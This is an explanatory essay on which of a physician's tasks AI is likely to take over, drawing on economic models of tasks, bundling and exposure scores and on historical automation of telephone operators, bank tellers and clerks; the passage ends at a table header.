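# Automating a physician's tasks and automating the physician: which clinical work AI is likely to take over first

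## Tasks, jobs and what physicians do

A physician is a medical doctor licensed to diagnose and treat illness, and the job combines many different tasks. In one morning a family doctor may hear a patient describe a pain, examine a knee, read a blood result, renew a prescription, explain a diagnosis to a worried relative, fill in an insurer's form and write all of it down. Computer programs can now do some of these tasks, in certain cases as well as the doctor does. Whether they will replace physicians or only take over parts of the work depends on which tasks can be automated and what happens to the tasks that remain.

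Economists who study automation distinguish tasks from jobs. A *task* is a unit of work with its own input and output. In reading a chest X-ray, for example, the input is an image and the output is a report. A *job* is the set of tasks that one person is hired and paid to do and is held responsible for. Reading chest X-rays is one of many tasks in the job of a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images. A job's *exposure* is a score for how much of its task list AI could do or speed up. If a program halves the time a family doctor needs to write up a visit, note-writing counts as exposed, even though no doctor has lost work.

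With *assistive AI*, a clinician reviews the program's output before it affects the patient's care. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. With *autonomous AI*, the output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. A camera system in a family doctor's office, for instance, checks a retina for diabetic eye disease and issues the result without an eye specialist looking at the picture. The same software could be used either way, but assistive use takes some of a doctor's time on every case, which limits how much labour it can save.

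### The task model of work

The usual economic account of machines and work goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). In it, Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following programmed instructions, as in record-keeping or calculation. "Nonroutine" tasks were those that people could do without being able to explain how. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell." They classed medical diagnosis as nonroutine, along with legal writing and managing people, and predicted that computers would make the people who did it more valuable.

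Their model fits on one line:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together, so computers are a perfect substitute for routine workers, and routine wages fall with the price of computing. N multiplies the contribution of R and C. Suppose β is one half and N stays at one unit. If cheap computing raises R + C from 1 to 4, output doubles, and so does the value of a little more nonroutine work. For example, when machines in a hospital laboratory produce four times as many blood results, someone who can interpret them becomes more valuable.

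American employment from 1960 to 1998 fitted this pattern. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by their task content, with the 1960 average set at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for nonroutine analytic work had risen to about 59, and the average for routine cognitive work had dropped to about 44. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. This is a correlation, though Autor and colleagues checked rival explanations such as rising education.

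People can also gain tasks that nobody did before. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. They call the arrival of new tasks in which people have the advantage the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slow employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Medicine has gained many new tasks, such as reading CT scans, which nobody did before the 1970s.

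Machine learning has since moved the line drawn in 2003 between tasks a machine can do and tasks it can't. A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules, so doctors' inability to fully explain how they diagnose no longer prevents a machine from doing it. Dranove and Garthwaite (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, argue that this changes which tasks a machine can take but not the economics. For each task, we still have to ask whether the machine does the work instead of a person or makes the person's other work more valuable.

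### Where the hours go

Nearly 18,000 American physicians answered a survey by the American Medical Association in 2024. They reported working an average of 57.8 hours a week, including 27.2 on direct patient care, 13 on indirect care (entering orders, writing notes, interpreting results, making referrals) and 7.3 on administration such as insurance forms and meetings (Berg, 2025, *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*). These categories leave about ten hours unaccounted for. The physicians also estimated their own time, so logs and stopwatches are better evidence.

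The largest set of logs comes from the electronic health record, the software in which doctors write notes, order tests and answer messages. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) covers 200,081 physicians who see outpatients. The software counted time while a doctor typed or moved the mouse, and stopped after five seconds of inactivity. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average physician spent 5.8 hours in the record: 2.3 on notes, 1.1 on reading the chart, 0.8 on orders, 0.8 on messages and 0.8 on everything else. Of those 5.8 hours, about two and a half fell outside clinic time, either before or after the day's appointments or on days that had none.

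Time spent in the electronic record varies widely by specialty. Primary care doctors spent 7.3 hours in it per eight scheduled hours, and they spent 50% more time on messages than the average physician. Doctors in orthopaedics, a surgical specialty, spent 3.3 hours in the record. The logs capture only computer use, so the low figure probably means that more of a surgeon's work happens away from the screen. Time per patient in two other surgical specialties is consistent with this. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* cites 5.9 minutes in the record per outpatient encounter for ophthalmology and 7.4 for otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat).

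In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* (Deeds, Hagan and colleagues, 2025), an observer watched 211 primary care visits over a shared screen at clinics for US veterans. The 23 clinicians included nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training and the authority to diagnose and prescribe. An in-person visit lasted 23.9 minutes, of which the clinician spent 8.4 in the record (3.3 writing, 2.8 reading and 2.3 ordering). Clinicians spent another 54 minutes on the record between patients in each four-hour session. The observer counted any moment of typing as record time, even if the clinician was also listening to the patient. Nearly all such studies have this weakness for the present purpose, because they record where a doctor's hands and eyes are, and a doctor scrolling through old results may also be making a diagnosis.

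The work also doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of visits. UCSF DoC-IT's *When Primary Care Physicians See Fewer Patients* describes 772 primary care doctors who cut their visits by a third on average, but whose time in the electronic health record fell by only 21%. Some of the work apparently comes from being responsible for a list of patients, whether or not they come in. I.M. Matters (2025), a publication for internists, reports a study in which the median full-time load was 1,668 patients and 61.8 hours a week.

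Hospital doctors spend an even smaller share of their time at the bedside. Reyes's *Hospitalists spend on average 18% of time in direct patient care* summarises a review of seven observational studies of hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, in which direct care took between 13% and 25% of their time. The underlying studies are weak, with quality scores of 2 to 5 stars out of 8. *How much time do emergency department physicians spend on medication-related tasks?* reports 386 hours of observation in Norwegian emergency departments, where physicians spent 11.7% of their time examining or treating patients, 15.9% on documentation and 33.3% talking about work or patients. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* puts computer use at more than a third of an emergency shift, and at about half when work after the shift is included.

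In Britain, *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* found that resident doctors, who are still in training, spent four hours on administration for every hour with patients. Oddly, those with electronic records spent more of their time on work that neither involved a patient nor needed a doctor: 44.1%, compared with 37.3% for those still using paper. Doctors still had to do the tasks that had been digitised. But digitisation did give software access to notes, results and messages, which it does not have to a bedside conversation or a hip replacement.

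### Two specialties compared

Physicians do jobs that have rather little in common. Dranove and Garthwaite compared what radiology and general internal medicine (the nonsurgical care of adults) billed in 2020 to Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. These were the five services that earned each specialty the most.

| Radiology | $ millions | Internal medicine | $ millions |
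|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 1,130 | Office visit, established patient | 1,760 |
| MRI scan | 526 | Follow-up hospital care | 1,300 |
| Mammography | 405 | Initial hospital care | 511 |
| Ultrasound | 322 | Annual wellness visit | 458 |
| X-ray | 284 | Follow-up nursing-home visit | 328 |

Radiologists bill for images, while internists bill for encounters with patients. Office, hospital and nursing-home visits make up about 87% of the payments for internists' top ten billed services. In the radiologists' top ten, X-rays were by far the most frequent service, at 32 million, or roughly two-fifths of the volume. They earned about $9 each, compared with $60 for a CT scan. A program that read every X-ray would therefore take over a large share of radiologists' tasks but under a tenth of the income from their top ten services.

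Bills omit much of what physicians do. Dranove and Garthwaite also looked at O*NET, a US database that describes each occupation through short task statements. Its 30 statements for radiologists include counselling patients about risks, taking biopsies, treating complications and teaching. Dranove told Kellogg Insight, "It's not just reading a film and writing a report" (*Will AI Eventually Replace Doctors?*, 2023). The first task on the internists' list is analysing records and test results to reach a diagnosis, which a program can attempt without contact with the patient.

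The two economists argue that how information reaches the person or machine making the decision matters most. If a program can interpret an image, a blood sample or a piece of tissue, a technician may be able to carry out its decisions without a physician. They suspect that radiologists and pathologists have good reason to worry, which echoes a famous 2016 forecast about radiologists. If someone has to draw the information out of a patient in conversation, AI makes that person more productive. But a nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic program might be able to do this instead of a physician, unless the case turns on nuances that only a doctor would catch. The economists say they lack the expertise to identify which conditions those are. Internists, who spend long hours with patients, could therefore lose some of this work to other people even if AI can't do it alone.

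### What an exposure score measures

Exposure scores start from lists like these. A person or a language model rates each O*NET statement for what AI could do with it, and the score is the average of those ratings, often weighted by each task's importance. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the best-known version, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. By that test, AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks in the jobs of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks for about 19%.

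Estimates of how much work AI could affect depend heavily on what the raters assume. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), reproduces the Eloundou estimate that a language model alone is relevant to about 14% of the tasks in an average occupation. The figure rises to between 30% and 34% with partial use of additional software built around the model. Earlier estimates differed more widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) cites a much-quoted study that rated whole occupations and found 47% of American employment in those at high risk. When other researchers rated individual tasks instead, the estimate fell to between 9% and 14%.

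To calculate their own score, for example, Gupta and Kumar multiply each task's importance in the occupation by a rating of AI's ability, a "coverage" factor and a local rate of adoption, then add up the results. Coverage is how far an AI agent could get through the task without handing it back to a person. It starts at 1 and loses 25% if the task statement has words like "counsel" or "negotiate", 30% for "diagnose" or "prescribe", 40% for signs of physical presence and 20% for emergencies and similar exceptions. Prescribing medication therefore gets 0.70.

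Gupta and Kumar concede that their word-matching is crude. Sorting patients into "diagnosis-related groups", which are billing categories, loses 30% of its coverage as if it were a diagnosis. The internists' list includes operating on patients, although the same list describes the specialty as nonsurgical. That task contains none of the paper's trigger words for physical presence, so word-matching alone would leave its coverage at 1. Any reduction in the product would have to come from the separate ability rating, which puts AI's manual dexterity at 0.10.

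The Eloundou study found the highest exposure in well-paid occupations that require a degree, a group that includes physicians. A physician's score also depends on a few decisions by the people who construct it. The 30% deduction for diagnosing and prescribing reflects law and accountability, and the Eloundou measure has no such deduction, so the same physician can score as more or less exposed with no change in what AI can do.

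Gupta and Kumar also dispute a premise of the earlier scores, that AI takes over tasks one at a time and the occupation survives with the tasks that remain. An AI agent can take a goal and carry out the whole sequence of steps. They argue that if one reviewer can catch the mistakes of fifty bookkeeping agents, the employer will abolish the bookkeeper's post rather than find the bookkeeper other work. That seems right for work that arrives and leaves in digital form. The argument applies much better to some medical work, such as reading scans sent from elsewhere, than to a ward round.

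### Why a high score can go with more jobs or fewer

A score doesn't measure what happens after a task becomes cheap. According to Imas, that depends on how many other tasks the job contains and whether people buy more of the service when its price falls. Autor and Thompson argue that it also depends on which tasks are automated. If a machine does the expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment tends to rise and wages stagnate or fall. If it does the simple part, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages rise while employment stays flat or shrinks.

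Their two examples are taxi drivers and proofreaders. Navigation software replaced the drivers' expert knowledge of the streets. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose 249%, and their hourly wages grew 16%, a little less than the 20% in other occupations. Spell-checkers automated the easy part of proofreading. Over the same period, employment in proofreading fell 60% and wages rose 44%.

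AI could make physicians' work more or less expert, since it is advancing on both the tasks that need the least expertise and those that need the most. Software that writes the notes would leave doctors with a more expert job, because note-writing takes hours but little medical knowledge, while software that diagnoses would take over the expertise itself. Licensing stops newcomers from crowding into medicine as they did into taxi driving, so employment might grow among nurse practitioners and physician assistants instead. Dranove and Garthwaite doubt that these groups would gain much, because their professions are easier to enter and new recruits would hold down their pay.

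## What ties a physician's tasks together

How a capable program changes a doctor's job depends on how easily the task it performs can be separated from the rest of the job. A hospital can send a blood sample to a laboratory across town and lose almost nothing. But if it asked one doctor to hear the patient's story, another to do the examination and another to explain the diagnosis, each would have to find out what the others already knew.

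A *bundle* is a set of tasks that an employer keeps in one job. When a task leaves the job, people may repeat work, miss context or disagree about who is responsible for a mistake. The *splitting cost* is the total of these losses. A bundle is strong if its splitting cost is high and weak if it is low.

### Strong and weak bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can give the AI to the worker, who still does both tasks but does one of them better. Or it can have the AI do that task on its own and pay a person to do only the other. Suppose the tasks are reading a scan and deciding with a surgeon what to do about it. With assistance, a radiologist uses software to read the scan and then talks to the surgeon. With autonomous supply, the software reads the scan and the radiologist only talks to the surgeon.

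In a weak bundle, AI takes over the task and the job narrows. Employment falls only once demand is inelastic enough that a lower price no longer brings in many more customers. For example, if each radiologist can report twice as many scans, a hospital needs the same number of radiologists only if it does twice as many scans. In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance, but the worker still supplies the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

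In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains that unpredictable demand is one cause of a strong bundle, meaning a set of tasks that is hard to split up. A patient may book an appointment for a repeat prescription and mention chest pain on the way out. If nobody can tell in advance which tasks a visit will need, dividing the work between a machine and a doctor means handing patients back and forth. Garicano's co-author Wu heard a similar objection from a manager at a Chinese customer-service firm that had used AI for two years, who said of such switching, "The coordination cost would be too high."

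Tasks also belong together if doing one makes a person better at another, which economists call a production spillover. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after speaking with the patient and studying the record. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, found that contextual information improved their performance, while AI predictions did not always. This is good evidence that context matters, but weaker evidence that the same person has to collect it, since a program with access to the patient's record could use some of that context too.

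Garicano's remaining cause is that when several contributors produce one result, it is hard to tell whose part went wrong. If AI drafts a treatment plan, a doctor signs it and the patient comes to harm, someone has to work out who is liable.

Radiology can be a weak bundle, although it is the usual example of a strong one. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese company that sells annual check-ups, mostly to employers. Radiologists at more than 150 branches read images and noted abnormalities. A chief general physician then combined their findings with the patient's other clinical information and wrote the final report, so the company had already separated image reading from the rest of the medical work.

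iKang began testing software in 2021 that reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas, and by 2025 it used the software everywhere. A radiologist still reads the full scan, but in about half the time, and usually from one of 16 regional centres. The number of radiologists fell from about 400 to 160 while the company continued to read about 8 million images a year. That works out at 50,000 images per radiologist, up from 20,000. Faster reading would account for a doubling. The rest presumably came from pooling the work and from keeping the more experienced radiologists. These are the company's own figures, and it has not published a controlled comparison.

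In the two-task model, AI threatens jobs mainly when it supplies a task autonomously, but iKang needed 60% fewer radiologists with AI that only assisted them. This is probably because the number of scans depends on how many employees iKang's clients send for check-ups, which has little to do with how fast radiologists read.

### The cost of starting again

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks what determines where one job ends and another begins. In the model, tasks differ in the expertise they require, and a job's wage depends on its most expert task. A doctor costs as much per hour when filling in an insurer's form as when making a diagnosis, so keeping simple tasks in the job uses up expensive time. But if someone else does them, that person has to reconstruct what the doctor already knew. The boundary between jobs settles where these two costs balance.

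Medicine has many such boundaries. *The Benefits of Integrating Electronic Medical Record Systems* cites an estimate that the average American primary care doctor in 2005 had to coordinate care with 229 other physicians in as many as 117 practices.

Standardised interfaces make a job easier to split. A laboratory analyser takes a labelled tube of blood and returns a number and its normal range, and its operators need to know almost nothing about the patient. In Gans's model, such automation splits a job. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the patient, automation can instead widen a job that needs a middle level of expertise, perhaps a nurse's.

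AI can also move these boundaries without doing any clinical tasks itself. Suppose a program turns a 300-page record into a reliable one-page summary. A nurse who has never met the patient could then take over a follow-up visit that previously only the patient's usual doctor could handle. The doctor would lose that task to the nurse, and an exposure score for the task would not have predicted it. Gans adds that protecting the most expert job can eliminate the less expert role that used to include the automated task, which matters for junior doctors.

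Better records don't remove all the difficulty of a hand-over. *Understanding How to Improve the Use of Clinical Coordination Mechanisms* examined how primary care and hospital doctors in Catalonia work together. The shared electronic record was the tool they used most, but they thought it insufficient for complex or urgent cases, which need direct conversation. A standard interface may therefore make simple cases easy to split off while leaving difficult ones almost as hard to split off as before.

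### One clinic visit in dollars

These costs fit into a single comparison. Splitting a task from a job pays when

wages saved > machine cost + splitting cost

In a hypothetical clinic, a program interviews patients before they see the doctor. The program costs $2 per patient, and the doctor's time costs $3 a minute. The doctor has to read the program's summary, and in some visits the summary doesn't make sense, so the doctor takes the whole history again.

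| | Simple complaint | Complicated patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's time saved on the history | 6 minutes, $18 | 10 minutes, $30 |
| Cost of the program | $2 | $2 |
| Reading the summary | 2 minutes, $6 | 5 minutes, $15 |
| Repeating the history | 1 visit in 5, $3.60 on average | 1 visit in 2, $15 on average |
| Gain or loss per visit | $6.40 gain | $2 loss |

The program does the same task in both columns and replaces more of the doctor's time with the complicated patient, yet the clinic loses money on that patient. So how strongly a task is bundled can vary from patient to patient. If the clinic can't tell at booking which patients are which, it has to accept losses on some splits to get the savings from others. The saving also depends on the doctor using the spare minutes to see another patient or do other useful work, because a salaried doctor who finishes early costs the clinic just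 as much.

The table leaves out harm to patients. Suppose that once in every 1,000 simple visits the program misses something serious that the doctor would have caught, and that each miss costs $10,000 on average. This adds $10 per visit to the splitting cost, which is more than the gain. To break even, the program could make at most one such miss in about 1,560 visits. A trial with a few hundred patients would probably record none, so it could show that the program saves time without settling whether the split is worthwhile.

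### When the quality of one task affects the others

The dollar example assumes that the quality of the doctor's remaining work doesn't change. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. It builds on the economist Michael Kremer's model, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

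Suppose a patient's care consists of five tasks: taking the history, examining the patient, choosing tests, making the diagnosis and choosing the treatment. The doctor does each at a quality of 0.90, which can stand for a 90% chance of getting it right. If the care succeeds only when all five are right, the chance of success is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.59

Now a machine takes the history at a quality of 0.99, and the doctor's other four tasks stay as they were:

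0.99 × 0.90⁴ = 0.65

The doctor also has more time for those four tasks. If the extra attention raises each of them to 0.92, the result is

0.99 × 0.92⁴ = 0.71

About half of the total improvement comes from the machine's better history and half from the doctor's extra attention, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. Even a machine that took slightly worse histories than the doctor, at 0.85, would raise the total from 0.59 to 0.61 if it freed enough time for the doctor to raise the other tasks to 0.92.

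The doctor's remaining work also becomes more valuable. Before the machine arrived, raising the quality of one task by 0.01 would have added 0.0066 to the total. Afterwards, the same improvement in one of the doctor's four remaining tasks adds 0.0077. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income, and why they think exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. A score that adds tasks up one by one leaves out this effect.

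Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and has more time to put a patient's findings together. But if the hospital's manager fills that time with more scans, the other four tasks stay at 0.90 and the result stays at 0.65. Splitting the work can also do harm, because a doctor who no longer hears the patient tell the story may examine and diagnose less well. If the other four tasks slip to 0.88, the result falls back to 0.59, even though the machine takes near-perfect histories.

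Multiplication is a strong assumption for medicine, because tasks can also make up for one another. A blood test may reveal what a hurried history missed. To that extent, the fall from 0.90 per task to 0.59 overall exaggerates how fragile care is, and the gains from focus are smaller too.

### Why neighbouring steps go together

The order of the work also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps, each of which a person can do by hand, do with AI or leave entirely to AI. Passing work from one person to another takes time, and so does checking what the AI has produced. But if the AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, a person has to check only the last one.

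Suppose software writes the note of a visit, picks the billing codes and fills in the insurer's form. The doctor could check each step, or let the software run all three together and check only the form. Each step added to the chain makes failure more likely. If each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time. But an added step requires no extra checking, so it can be worth giving the AI a step that the doctor would do better, just to avoid stopping in the middle. This departs from the usual economic rule that each task goes to whoever has the comparative advantage in it.

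One check at the end is enough only if it would catch the earlier mistakes. A doctor looking over the insurer's form may not notice that the note left out an allergy.

To test the idea, Demirer and colleagues combined the O*NET task lists with ratings of AI exposure and Anthropic's data on what people use its AI for. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other. When a similar step appears in different occupations, AI is more likely to do it where it also does the neighbouring steps. Among occupations with equal shares of exposed steps, AI does less of the work where those steps are scattered. These findings fit the theory, but they are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation.

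Their own example compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research and prepares slides and examples before the lecture, so AI can do all of this in one run. A tutor does similar things between questions to the student, which makes them harder to hand over. A family doctor's visit looks more like tutoring. The doctor asks a question, presses on the abdomen, looks up an old result and asks something else, typing throughout.

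A strong bundle makes it hard for AI to take over tasks one at a time, but it does not rule out a machine that can do them all. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to enter tutoring as a complete tutor, once it is good enough to run the whole session. If the same holds for medicine, small improvements in AI might change little about an ordinary visit for years, and then a program that could conduct the whole visit would change a great deal at once. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano calls the level at which AI can work alone the "autonomy threshold". This threshold separates cruise control from a self-driving car, and it rises as tasks become more entangled.

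### What happens when care is divided

If splitting work is as inefficient as these models assume, care should be less efficient for patients who already receive it from many organisations. Agha, Ericson and Zhao (2020), in *The Impact of Organizational Boundaries on Healthcare Coordination and Utilization*, measured how concentrated each patient's care was within organisations. Sicker people see more specialists, so comparing patients at a single moment would be misleading. The study instead followed patients who moved to another region or had to find a new primary care doctor because theirs left the market.

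Patients who switched to a doctor whose care was one standard deviation more concentrated used 21% less healthcare. Diabetes care improved, and Agha and colleagues found no associated increase in emergency or hospital use, so the reduction doesn't seem to reflect worse care. Patients who moved to regions with more concentrated care also used less of it. Divided care most likely leads to repeated tests and visits that patients don't need.

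The 21% result held after Agha and colleagues adjusted for how many different providers a patient saw, so the boundary between organisations seems to matter separately from the number of people involved. This suggests that splitting off some of a physician's tasks may have much smaller drawbacks when the AI works inside the clinic's own records than when it is an app from a separate company that can't see them. This is a loose inference, though, because the study concerns organisations staffed by people.

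Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Causes and Consequences of Fragmented Care Delivery*, which also follows Medicare patients who move, associates a one-standard-deviation increase in a region's fragmentation with 10% more care. *Outpatient Care Fragmentation and Acute Care Utilization* found that among high-risk American veterans receiving primary care at home, those with more fragmented outpatient care made more emergency visits in the following year. It also notes that studies in some other settings found no such link or the opposite one.

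Keeping tasks together can also harm patients. Afendulis and Kessler (2007), in *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care*, studied older Medicare patients with coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Some received their diagnosis from a cardiologist who could also provide surgical treatment, and others from one who could not. A cardiologist who can provide surgery has a reason to favour it, since a diagnosis that calls for it brings in more work, but may also know better which patients would benefit.

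Diagnosis by a cardiologist who could also operate improved the choice of patients for surgery, which lowered spending and led to better outcomes. It also raised spending on any given treatment and worsened care for patients who did not have surgery. On balance, spending rose and health outcomes were about the same. NBER's *Cost Effects of Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment* uses a mechanic's adage, "half the cost is opening the engine block," to illustrate the case for combining diagnosis and treatment.

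Money may not be the only source of the bias. *Cardiac testing choices by physician specialty in the CMR-IMPACT trial* looked at patients admitted with a possible heart attack. Those under an interventional cardiologist, who treats the heart through thin tubes in the blood vessels, were more likely than those under other doctors to have invasive angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries taken through such a tube. One explanation is that interventional cardiologists find the procedure convenient because they can do it without consulting anyone. Another is that they believe in it more. When the trial assigned patients to an MRI scan first, the two groups of doctors used angiography at similar rates.

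Separating diagnosis from treatment therefore has a benefit to weigh against its drawbacks. A diagnostic program could provide that separation if its owner earned nothing from the treatment. If the hospital that performs the procedures owned the program, the financial incentive to recommend them could still influence how the program is set up.

### What a task list leaves out

All of these models assume that a job's tasks can be written down. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts this in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. Radiologists had embraced AI and their numbers were still growing, even though he knew of no identified task at which they outperformed it. That is strange if a job is only a set of tasks. Narayanan suspects that most people would deny that their own job could be divided into well-defined tasks and automated by automating each one. The idea seems plausible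 for other people's jobs because we know less about them.

Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains the growth while keeping the task model. Radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis. Programs that beat them on standard tests often did less well in hospitals, so the claim that radiologists were not the best at anything was too strong. Regulators and insurers were also reluctant to approve or fully pay for autonomous reading. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West 2025) puts more weight on the law. If patients may not legally replace a radiologist with AI, the fact that radiologists still have jobs is weak evidence of what the technology could do.

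These replies address radiology better than Narayanan's general point. A list of tasks leaves out the work of deciding which task a patient needs, or noticing that the question on the referral form is the wrong one. Garicano's unpredictable demand covers some of this work, but he treats it as a reason why listed tasks stay together in one job, when it may be work that nobody listed. The task model did predict the outcome well at iKang, which had reduced its radiologists' job to nearly one well-defined task. Narayanan's objection is strongest for jobs like the family doctor's, where any list of tasks is probably too short.

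### Four conditions for handing over a task

A program can be accurate and still not be able to take a task out of a physician's job. The costs in these models imply four further conditions for autonomous AI, the *hand-over conditions*:

1. The input reaches the machine without a doctor. If a doctor has to examine the patient or explain the background before the program can start, much of the doctor's time remains in the task. Gans's standardised interfaces meet this condition, as when a technician photographs a retina.

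2. Errors are detectable and limited. Someone has to be able to notice a mistake before it does serious harm, without redoing the whole task. Otherwise the checking uses up the wages saved, or rare mistakes cost more than the program saves, as in the clinic example. When task qualities multiply, an unnoticed error also spoils the work that follows.

3. Exceptions are cheap to pass on. Some patients will fall outside the limits set for the program, and it then has to hand them to a clinician, which is called *escalation*. This is cheap if the program recognises such cases early and the clinician can continue from its work. It is expensive if the clinician has to start again, as with half of the complicated patients in the table.

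4. Someone can lawfully answer for the result. When a doctor no longer reviews each case, the law must allow the program to act, and a company, clinic or doctor must accept responsibility for what it does.

All four conditions have to hold at once. A program that reads a photograph perfectly but has no legal permission to issue a result still needs a doctor's signature, and a program with permission saves the doctor little work if it sends half its patients back. Assistive AI can still speed up a task that fails one of the conditions, and at iKang that was enough to reduce the number of doctors. Whether the conditions hold can also depend on the patient. A clinic might let a program renew blood pressure tablets for a stable patient but have the doctor do it for someone whose kidneys are failing.

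## What happened when other professions' tasks were automated

Machines took over large parts of the work in several occupations long before AI could attempt a diagnosis, with very different effects on employment. Telephone operators almost disappeared. Bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after the cash machine arrived, then began to lose them. Computers took over routine work from two kinds of clerk, and one group shrank by a third while the other nearly tripled. The outcome depended on how many tasks were left for people, how much skill those tasks required, and how much more of the service customers wanted.

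### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Connecting calls was nearly the whole job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, introduced mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, which let callers dial for themselves.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compares cities that had switched from manual to automatic telephone exchanges with similar cities that had not yet switched. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80% and never recovered. The job had employed only about 2% of working women that age, but turnover was so high that automation may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15% of the young women in some cohorts.

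Young women who reached working age after telephone exchanges were automated were no less likely to have a job. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, for similar or slightly lower wages. This adjustment worked less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, even if they had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

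Even so, AT&T was slow to automate. Inventors had produced mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began to install it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) attribute the delay to the operators' connections with nearly every other part of the business, which meant that replacing the switchboard required changing much of what depended on it. So even a simple task that filled a whole job was hard to separate from the work around it, and this delayed automation but didn't prevent it.

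### Bank tellers

The cash machine is the usual example of automation that left jobs intact. American banks began installing them in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. They took over two of the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Because each branch had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial products and getting to know customers, especially small businesses.

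These figures imply that urban banks employed about 7% fewer tellers, since each branch had 13/20 as many and the number of branches rose by 43%. Yet Bessen reports that total teller employment did not fall, and he writes in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, that it grew after the machines became common. Growth outside the average urban market presumably made up the difference.

Bessen concludes more generally from such cases that automating all of a job must reduce employment in it, but automating most of it need not. In the nineteenth century, power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%. Mills had to sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers at work. They sold more than that, because cloth became much cheaper and people wanted a lot of it.

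Demand for bank branches, by contrast, fell. The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the US central bank. *Where's The Bank* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) found that the number fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024, while the average distance to the nearest branch grew by at most 0.28 miles. Banks were probably closing branches near other branches, including some they had opened to compete for customers.

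Teller jobs declined as bank branches closed. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that employment has fallen nearly 30% since 2010, and job advertisements have fallen by almost two-thirds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects another 13% decline by 2035. Cash machines had taken over tasks inside the branch, but phones gave customers less reason to go there. Customers can now deposit a cheque by photographing it, and one teller can serve several branches by video.

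Tellers' pay rose as their employment fell. In 2020, according to an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide, the median teller earned $32,620 a year, or 78% of the median for all jobs. By 2025 it was $43,030, or 84%. Pay may have risen because the remaining work is harder, but it also rose quickly in other low-wage American jobs in those years. The job still requires only a high school diploma and a short period of training.

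### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In 1980 accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled stock lists and computed prices. Computers took over much of the work in both jobs during the same period. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use the two jobs to argue that exposure to automation does not by itself predict what happens to a job.

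| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
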